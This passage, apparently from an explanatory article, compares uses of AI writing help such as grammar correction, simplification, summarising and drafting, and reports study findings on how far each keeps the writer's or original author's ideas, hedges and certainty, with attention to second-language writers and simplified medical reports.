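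The most relevant test for people writing in a second language is by Cowgill and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT made it easier to recognise the experts among writers from non-English-speaking countries. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their essay experiment, so we can't tell from it whether people who struggle with English lose as much of their own opinion, or gain more by being able to express it.

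### Which uses keep the writer's ideas?

A model preserves ideas best when somebody has already written them down and it has little to add or leave out.

| Use | Where the ideas come from | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for arguments or feedback | Mostly the writer | Essays much like those written without AI |
| Correcting grammar | The writer | Small changes on average, but one reversed conclusion |
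| Simplifying a specialist text | The original author | Better understanding, with some changes in certainty |
| Summarising or relaying | The author, but the model selects | Main facts kept, doubts and opposing views often lost |
| Drafting most of the text | Largely the model | More neutral essays that felt less personal |

Several of these findings rest on a single experiment, and the last may partly reflect which people chose to let the chatbot write. A good comprehension score doesn't guarantee that a simplified medical report is faithful to the original. A patient could answer every question about the diagnosis correctly without knowing that the radiologist only suspected it, if no question covered how sure the radiologist was.

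The people who gain most from an AI's help have the hardest time checking the result. A fluent writer will probably notice that an edit has changed "may" to "does". Someone who asked for help because English is their third language may not, although they can compare the numbers, names and hedges in the two versions, or translate the edited one back into their own language. A patient who receives only a simplified medical report can't compare it with the original, so hospitals that send simplified reports should include the originals.
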